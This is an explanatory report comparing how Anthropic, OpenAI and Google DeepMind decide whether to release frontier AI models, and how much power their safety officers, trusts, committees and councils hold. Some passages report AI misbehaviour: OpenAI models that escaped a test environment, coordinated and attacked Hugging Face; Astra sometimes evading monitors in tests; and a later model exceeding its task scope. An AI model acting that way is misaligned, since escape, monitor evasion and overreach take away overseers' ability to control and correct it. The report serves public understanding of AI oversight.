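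Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, protect the people who make them from retaliation, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it couldn't substantiate. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and may choose to tell the public. The policy bars non-disparagement agreements that would stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. Since February 2026, staff have been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation before making a formal report.

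This channel could matter a great deal to an officer whom the chief executive had overruled. If the policy does require the officer's approval, a launch without it is a breach that any employee who knew about it could report, so the board would hear of it from someone other than the chief executive. But if the officer gave in and approved the launch, nobody would have broken a rule, and a colleague who disagreed with the judgement would have nothing to report.

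Some colleagues would know enough to disagree, because Anthropic shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Until July it had to share the complete report with all staff holding regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. About once a year it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good.

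### The board and the trust

The trust elects and removes four of the board's seven directors, though one of the four needs additional approval. A board majority can normally dismiss a chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023, so the trust has a lot of indirect power over Amodei, but it is much less clear whether it has any direct power over a model.

Shortly before the IPO, the trust was entitled to elect a majority of the board but had not filled all its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, listed the directors as of early October. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and, by elimination, Chris Liddell. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay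 Kreps resigned in May, which left three directors on each side. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties.

Anthropic's IPO filing describes a board safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of models, a role well short of a right to approve each release. According to the filing, a group called the Frontier Red Team studies before each release whether the model could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to release the model, delay it, restrict access or keep it from general use.

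Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, read the prospectus and told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that he didn't think he had seen "any explicit mandate" to defer to the board on decisions such as whether to release a dangerous model. He called the structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance, but also a gamble on the character of five people. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which he thought could either preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

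The trust can stop a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, but its other powers over safety decisions are mostly rights to information. Anthropic must brief it regularly on training, test results and safeguards. Before the IPO, the charter also entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The notice gave the trustees time to act through the directors they had chosen. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust's power more broadly, as the ability to stop company decisions.

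The most useful of these powers dates from April 2026, when Anthropic let the trust request an outside review of any Risk Report and approve the reviewers. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers cannot have close personal ties to anyone there. Reviewers see nearly everything and publish their own findings, including any disagreements.

Anthropic must complete a review with at least one outside party if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out significant information. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each declare the redactions significant, and making that declaration is one of the few things the officer can clearly do without anyone else's agreement.

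An outside review can embarrass the company, but it can't hold up a launch. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do. By then the chief executive and the officer have usually made their decision, and the reviewers still have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and it may require this later.

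### Who can overrule the trust?

The IPO gave the founders firm control over ordinary shareholder votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, sharing 49.9 per cent of the vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
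| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1 per cent of the vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |

The founders' holding company has a single Class F share, which is enough to elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't elect. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. McCandlish, the former Responsible Scaling Officer, and Kaplan, who later took the post, were both among the company's initial members, so each had a say in how the founders voted the share.

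The trust's share has no expiry date. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after giving notice to a board committee, and trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. One of the five seats was empty when Anthropic filed the prospectus. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security.

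None of the trustees is best known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". A trustee who can't test a model can still ask why the company ignored the people who tested it. But trustees who can't assess the evidence themselves will depend heavily on the company's briefings, so their right to call in outside reviewers matters more than it might seem.

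The original design of the trust included a failsafe that let a supermajority of stockholders override it, and the required majority grew over time as the technology became more powerful, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By late 2025, an override required either 85 per cent of the voting stock or 75 per cent of the founders' shares together with half of the earliest preferred stock and 75 per cent of the other voting preferred stock.

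After Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026, the writer loops could no longer find a provision in it for overriding the trust. The trust's share could become ordinary stock only with the trust's own consent and large majorities of several other classes. The writer inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic published the agreement with its IPO papers a few weeks later. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and the employees together to overrule the trust. This is presumably one of the limited matters on which Class E stock votes.

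If that is right, the trust is a check on Amodei and the officer, but they, the other founders and their staff could remove it with a good deal of agreement. Employees who joined Anthropic because of its mission might refuse, and a public fight with Bernanke would be unpleasant for a listed company. Mowshowitz also expects the trust to end up running the company once enough founders have left.

Outside shareholders can do much less. To enforce the trust agreement in court, an investor or group must have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it throughout the case. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, but both hold Class N shares, which on this wording would not seem to count. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company have separate rights to enforce the agreement. An ordinary investor who thought the company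 was ignoring the trust would have to rely on one of them to sue.

Most investors are more likely to push for a launch than to oppose one. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the year from 30 September, and that nearly all of its longer-term commitments are for computing and infrastructure. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also tells investors in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve its own AI. A long delay would therefore hurt the company both financially and competitively. But Anthropic estimates that it kept about $117 billion from the offering and a private share sale alongside it, so it can afford to wait.

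### What happened in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to put a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

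This substantial restriction on a commercially valuable product lasted about two months. The record attributes the decision to Anthropic as a company, and it is unclear whether Amodei, the officer or the board made it. The policy may not have required the restriction. Anthropic's four capability thresholds cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage their developers, and automated research. None of them concerns hacking, and Anthropic's notes on this year's revisions don't mention adding or removing one. The case is therefore good evidence that the company will hold a model back, but weak evidence about the officer's power to make it do so.

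In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the threshold for automated research then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It replaced the policy two weeks later and adjusted the threshold's definition in April and July. Under the July text, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, probably because of automated research. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

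The filing is a company statement that doesn't name an individual decision-maker, although interpreting the policy is one of the officer's duties. Whether the announcement makes an outside review compulsory is also open to interpretation. The requirement applies to a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic based its announcement on models that don't exist yet, so someone could argue that none of its current models counts as highly capable and that no review is due. The trust could settle the matter by requesting a review.

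The announcement also brings Anthropic closer to the point where its commitments about competitors would apply. Anthropic has promised that if it expects to develop a highly capable model soon and has clear evidence that nobody else will, it will delay until it can show that the risk is contained. Such evidence would be hard to find because OpenAI and Google are releasing models of similar strength.

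On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so the delay came before training began. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the IPO filing as a sign that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

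Amodei is the only person on record as speaking for the decision to postpone the training run, though he may have consulted the officer, the board and the trust first. The policy didn't require him to find that any threshold or competitor commitment applied, since Anthropic is free to pause whenever it likes. The officer's approval matters when the company wants to go ahead with development, which includes starting a training run. The officer's next opportunity to refuse is therefore in January, when Anthropic plans to start the postponed run.

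## Who has the last word on a release at OpenAI?

At OpenAI, an internal group advises on whether to release a model, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the decision. A committee of the board can then halt the release. Since October 2025, that right has rested partly on an agreement that California's attorney general can enforce in court. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the safety officer decide on releases together.

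### The group that advises

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) works under the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A chatbot that worsened its users' mental health would normally fall outside the framework.

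For each model, the group receives a Capabilities Report with the test results. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a danger threshold, or ask for deeper testing. If the model has crossed one, staff also compile a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could occur, which safeguards are in place, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

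The group decides a few questions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and has the final say on whether the framework covers an ambiguous case. These powers are much weaker than a veto, but they help determine which models get a full review.

Altman or his delegate makes all final decisions on deployment, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can do so without the group's advice. Leadership also picks the group's chair and can reappoint members when their terms end. The chair makes any final decision the group needs to make, and OpenAI expects the role to rotate. OpenAI sets out no procedure for a member who disagrees with the chair, beyond the policy on raising concerns that is open to every employee.

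If OpenAI's understanding of a model's safety suddenly changes, it can ask the group to process a report urgently, and the chair should coordinate an immediate response with leadership. This emergency process doesn't let the chair stop anything alone.

Altman also controls the rules. The group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides, as it does with the group's other recommendations. OpenAI can lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI's framework requires no extra approval for this, whereas Anthropic's board and trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on a similar argument.

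| Who | Part in a release | Who chooses them | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Advises | OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Chief executive or delegate | Decides | The company's board chooses the chief executive, who chooses any delegate | The safety committee, or the board |
| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees, and can block | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Possibly the foundation's full board |

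The last row shows a stronger committee than the framework describes. Under the framework, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand information from leadership, but "the Board" has the power to reverse a decision. The SSC's stronger powers come from other documents and took almost two years to develop.

### From the boardroom crisis to an independent committee

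OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. An employee revolt and heavy investor pressure brought him back four days later. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal.

The crisis bears on any future dispute over releasing a model, although it was not one itself. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and no higher body overruled them, but employees and investors made the decision impossible to sustain. A committee that halted a valuable launch could face pressure from the same people. The halt would probably be easier to defend, though, because a delayed model is a much smaller loss to them than a dismissed chief executive.

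A month later, on 18 December, OpenAI adopted the first version of its framework, in beta. The framework created the advisory group and a dedicated Preparedness team, and limited the development and deployment of models based on their level of risk, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The chief executive made the decisions. The board had the formal power to reverse them, but most of its members had just been replaced after a confrontation with him.

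OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations on critical safety decisions. Its members included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. One of the committee's first tasks was a 90-day review. On 16 September 2024, OpenAI announced that it would become an independent board committee chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. OpenAI (2025), an update on the company's voluntary commitments, describes the committee's job as overseeing major model releases.

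The dispute over Altman's conduct came up again in May 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit brought by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. Former directors criticised Altman's honesty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofits, said that a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming that the lawyer would prove these claims, so his testimony isn't evidence that they were true.

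### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The company needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, not to object. The version they accepted in October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns only 26 per cent of the company but controls it through the power to appoint and remove all of its directors.

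The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out California's conditions. It gives the committee the authority to require safety measures, including a halt to a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would have allowed the launch. The committee could therefore stop a launch even if Altman had followed the framework and had the advisory group's full support.

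A second clause may be stronger. The foundation and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If a launch needs the committee's approval, the committee can block it by doing nothing. The clause refers to processes and practices for both developing and deploying models, so it may also apply to training and internal use. But OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which decisions need approval.

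The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out nearly identical terms and calls the committee "a critical decision maker". In both states, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. California's text explicitly applies the same rule to the committee's members. A director who allowed a launch to protect revenue would be breaking this rule, but the motive would be very hard to prove.

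Robert Bartlett, a law and business professor at Stanford, said OpenAI's deal with California envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee and found it unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee the company, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

### Who can enforce the conditions, and for how long?

The memorandum is between California's attorney general and the foundation, and the San Francisco Superior Court hears their disputes. An employee or outside researcher who thought OpenAI had ignored its committee would presumably have to persuade the attorney general to act. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Neither attorney general reviews individual models under these terms. They can protect the committee's authority but can't easily make the committee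 use it.

The memorandum has no end date and ends only if both sides agree in writing. The foundation's control of the company is less secure because it depends on a special class of shares, which the foundation's board can give up. The foundation would have to give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The clauses on the committee don't mention these shares, but if the foundation lost control of the company, the committee would have to rely entirely on its contract.

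The memorandum doesn't settle whether the foundation's full board can reverse the committee. The committee's authority comes from a written consent that the board passed unanimously on 15 September 2024, and a board can normally take back what it has delegated. The foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to this authority, but it doesn't expressly need permission. But the foundation has also agreed that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases. If the board abolished that power, the attorney general would have a good case that the foundation had broken the agreement. The case would be weaker if the board only overruled a particular halt.

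The board could presumably also get around the committee more easily, by replacing its chair, Kolter, with another director who sits only on the foundation's board. Neither state's terms give committee members a fixed tenure or protect them from removal. California's memorandum names Kolter as the chair at the time of the restructuring, and Delaware describes him as the initial chair. The director of Naval Reactors has a fixed term and so is better protected from removal.

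### How independent is the committee?

The committee had four members when Fortune (2025) published an interview with Kolter shortly after the deal. He said they considered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential dangers, so the committee's concerns are broader than the advisory group's. A badly designed chatbot that harmed people's mental health could be grounds for a halt.

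For most of the committee's first year under the deal, Kolter was the only foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board. His committee colleagues were therefore responsible both for the company's success and for deciding whether to stop its products. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Aprill thought the settlement offered more protection than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have made charitable grants. But she warned that it was very hard to judge the governance of a company that has to publish so little.

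To address the problem of shared directors, OpenAI has put a few people on the foundation's board but not the company's. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. In September 2026 the foundation appointed as a director Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, and he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Directors who sit on both boards must also take annual training on their duties to each.

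Delaware and California had both required a second director to serve only on the foundation's board within a year, and Christiano was appointed a few weeks before the deadline. His appointment meets Delaware's wording. California's text requires "at least one current NFP director", where NFP means the nonprofit. On a strict reading, one of the directors in October 2025 would have had to leave the company's board. The clause was presumably meant to get a second independent director, and appointing a specialist in AI safety serves that purpose better than following the strict reading would.

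The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards. They also run companies that OpenAI features as customers on its website, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report by members of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI.

The critics also found no public evidence that the foundation had staff to support its oversight of the company. The committee consists of part-time directors, and in early September the foundation still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to deny the foundation's oversight role. The company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably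 requires, free of charge. If the two disagree about what that means, the foundation's board decides, so the board could insist on help if the committee lacks it.

### Has the committee ever stopped anything?

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony under oath on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee's questions or requests for more data before its final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

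Kolter's testimony is better evidence than exists for most corporate safety bodies, because he gave it under oath and described actual use of the committee's power. It also suggests that the committee reviews important models before their release. But the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee feared. The company accepted the requests he described, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if Altman refused one. The company may have agreed because it respects the committee, or because the delays were too short to cause much trouble.

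Two months later, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed a more serious problem. Its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests didn't need to stop. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

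It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation. The models were still in testing, so the power to halt a release would have come too late. The committee could have helped only by using its wider authority over development, and only if it had known about a problem whose significance OpenAI's own staff had missed.

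### The Astra release

The next test concerned Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached that conclusion the night before. It imposed stricter security controls and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them.

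On 18 August, OpenAI went further by pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and starting to prepare another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company cited both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as signs of growing risk. Only days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

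Under the old framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It didn't make the update in time. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards for Astra instead of drawing on standards it had already written. Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development depends on whether the controls it announced on 7 August count as specified safeguards. The framework leaves that judgement to the advisory group and Altman.

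OpenAI restarted the training run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the Critical threshold, and two days later it released GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after its first warning. A limited set of business customers got access first, and paying subscribers were due to follow within days. The general version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, while approved security customers can use the model for defence but not to develop attacks. The US government reviewed Astra before its release under a voluntary arrangement whose details are secret, according to Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026).

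The committee presumably cleared the launch, because the California memorandum requires its approval and Kolter had described a final review. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, mentions neither the committee nor the advisory group. The public therefore can't tell whether the committee asked for changes, or whether its members voted on the model or just raised no objection.

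Someone at OpenAI accepted a risk that the company considered significant. The overview reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at respecting safety limits, but that its reasoning was harder to monitor. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Under the framework, Altman or his delegate decides whether to accept this kind of remaining risk. The committee could have required a delay until the monitoring improved, but evidently didn't. That may have been reasonable, since the evasions happened mostly in tests that asked for them.

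In late September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks. The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a release for safety reasons even when competitors are moving quickly. But the company announced it as its own choice, so the advisory group, Altman or the committee could have made it.

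### The people the committee depends on

Part-time directors need specialists who can tell them when something is wrong, and OpenAI's record of keeping such specialists is disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, but the company said the team remained. OpenAI's head of safety systems also announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack.

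In October, Digital Market Reports reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. The August pause and the decision on GPT-6.1 support its claim about slowing down. Robinson's resignation should concern the committee's members, who have to rely on what the company's staff write and tell them, but it isn't evidence that anyone overruled the committee.

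In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its published safety plan. The group argued that if the plan's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the launch, according to Fortune (2026). The California attorney general's office told the magazine that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but didn't confirm an investigation. The same office is responsible for enforcing the memorandum that protects the committee.

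## What can Google DeepMind's safety councils decide?

Google promises not to release a model that reaches certain capabilities until someone inside the company finds the remaining risk acceptable. In February 2025 Google DeepMind named three councils that might take part in such decisions. It dropped the names that September, and its April 2026 framework doesn't restore them. The lab is part of Google and has nothing like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation above it, so Google's management decides how much power the councils have.

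### The councils and who runs them

The Responsibility and Safety Council is the lab's internal review group. It monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments, according to a December post on the lab's partnership with the UK AI Security Institute (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2025 its chairs included the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim (Google DeepMind, 2025). It is unclear when the council started. An automated summary of Google DeepMind's (2023) statement for that year's AI safety summit in Britain mentions a Responsible AI Council, which may or may not be the same body.

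The AGI Safety Council deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, led it as of April 2025. The lab said then that the council analysed risks and made recommendations, which suggests an advisory role, but in February the lab had listed it among the bodies that could approve decisions.

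The third body, the Google Trust & Compliance Council, belongs to Google as a whole. The lab listed it without describing its chair, members or duties.

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), on how the company governs AI, describes two more bodies. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes recommendations to the board and management about the long term. Google mentions neither of the lab's two safety councils in describing these bodies.

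| Body | Who runs it or sits on it | Role | Kind of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | The chief operating officer co-chaired it in 2025 | Reviews safety assessments; could approve response plans in early 2025 | Unclear since September 2025 |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg led it in 2025 | Recommends safety measures; could approve response plans in early 2025 | Advises; any right to approve is unclear since September 2025 |
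| Google Trust & Compliance Council | Not stated in the framework | Could approve response plans in early 2025 | Unclear since September 2025 |
| Launch Review forum | Not stated in Google's report | Approves model releases | Probably blocks |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Makes long-term recommendations | Advises |

The body with the clearest power over a release is therefore the forum, about which Google has published very little.

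### What could the councils approve?

Google DeepMind adopted its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm without added safeguards. One of them concerns models that would help people with modest resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The lab also sets alert thresholds slightly below these levels as an early warning.

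The second version of the framework, published in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), required a response plan for a model that reached an alert threshold. The plan would be "reviewed and approved by appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The plan could involve putting the model's release, or even its further development, on hold until adequate safeguards were ready.

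"Approved" is a stronger word than "reviewed", because a council that must approve a plan can normally refuse one that would let a launch go ahead too soon. But the councils' approval applied to the plan, not the launch, and the words "such as" and "and/or" let the lab choose which councils to ask. The framework didn't require all three to agree, and it didn't make a council's refusal final.

A separate rule barred the general release of a model that had reached a critical level until "the appropriate corporate governance body" found its safety case adequate. A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. The rule gave that body the power to block a release, but the lab didn't specify which body it was.

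### A veto without a named holder

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published in September, kept the rule about launches but dropped the names of the councils and the sentence about putting a model on hold. Google DeepMind (2025) highlighted "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" in its announcement, but readers could no longer tell from the framework who might make them.

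Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) followed on 17 April and was still the latest version Google DeepMind listed in late July. Once a model has reached a threshold, Google may deploy it outside the company only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the remaining risk. A "function" could be a council, a department or a single executive. A new section on governance describes legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures", without naming anyone.

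In a mostly favourable review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a GovAI team member objected that Google doesn't explain who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

This vagueness could give Google a way around a refusal. If a council refused to clear a model, Google's leaders could decide that some other body was the appropriate one and still be following the framework. Google may well have internal rules that prevent this. It could settle the question by publishing the reviewing body's charter, including who chooses the body for each model.

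Some changes have strengthened the rule. In early 2025 it applied to general release, and it now applies to external deployments more broadly. It also covers high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, if the model could greatly speed up that research or get around basic human oversight. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, for significant rather than severe harm, which bring some models under review earlier.

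### Which models never reach the reviewers?

A model that reaches none of the thresholds automatically counts as an acceptable risk, so the staff who test models often decide whether the risk is acceptable before any council could. Google runs a full assessment before a new model's first external release, but later versions need another only if they have meaningfully improved and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasoning.

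For misuse risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, the reviewers rule only on external deployment. Google's staff can use a model that has crossed the biological threshold, and developers can keep training it, without that ruling. Google still has to judge that it has protected the model's weights well enough. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its employees.

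Even when the reviewers must rule, they have wide discretion to approve a release. They can allow a small release to trusted testers without a full capability assessment. They can also consider that a competitor's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, which makes the added risk of Google's model look small. Unlike Anthropic, Google requires no extra approval for a decision that relies heavily on this argument.

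The loosest condition concerns the theft or publication of a model's weights. Google recommends a level of security for each threshold, but can accept less if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Publishing weights is irreversible, so this decision deserves a named decision-maker more than most, but the framework assigns it only to "we".

### Who could go ahead anyway?

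Google's framework has no rule for overruling the reviewers. The head of Google DeepMind, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Alphabet's board are best placed to do it. The known council leaders are executives of the lab, who presumably answer to its head. The mention of escalation procedures suggests that disputes can move upwards, but it does not show who settles them or whether the launch is put on hold during a dispute.

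Google can also change the rule. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review new versions of the framework, but Google doesn't promise to require their approval. The public would see a weaker version once Google published it, just as it saw that the council names had disappeared. It would be much harder for the public to see an executive overrule a council in a single case. Google says it aims to share information with governments if a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", but Google decides whether a model does.

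### The independence DeepMind asked for

DeepMind's founders once tried to put their technology beyond this kind of control. After Google bought the company in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence. The talks ended without a deal in late April 2021, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). DeepMind's managers had proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. They reportedly argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build.

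Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Google's current framework doesn't mention that board. The AGI Futures Council is also made up of senior insiders, but it only makes recommendations.

The failed talks are good evidence that the parent company holds final control, because DeepMind's leaders asked for something only it could grant, and it refused. The talks concerned ownership and legal structure, though, and don't show that Google has ever overridden a safety decision about a model.

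Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who led the lab, came to rely on personal influence instead. He told his biographer that he had first wanted to ensure safety in a "trustless" way, meaning one that didn't depend on anyone's good faith, but then decided to build real trust and have a seat at the table when safety questions came up. Alex Turner, who quit after trying to stop a deal between Google and the Pentagon, quoted these remarks in Transformer in July 2026 and asked what that seat had achieved. Google had signed the deal despite internal objections. Turner was not a neutral observer, and the safety councils may never have considered the deal, since it was a contract rather than a model release. Still, it is a fair example of how little people's objections count when they have no right to decide.

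How much influence a seat carries also depends on who holds it. On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over leadership of Google DeepMind. Hassabis became the unit's chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). A Google spokesperson described this as an expanded role focused on science and long-term strategy.

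Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that losing Hassabis as chief executive without a replacement meant Google was partly absorbing the lab. Google disputes this, and its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Research autonomy doesn't necessarily include a say over releases. If the engineers are right, a dispute about a launch will probably reach Google's management sooner than it used to.

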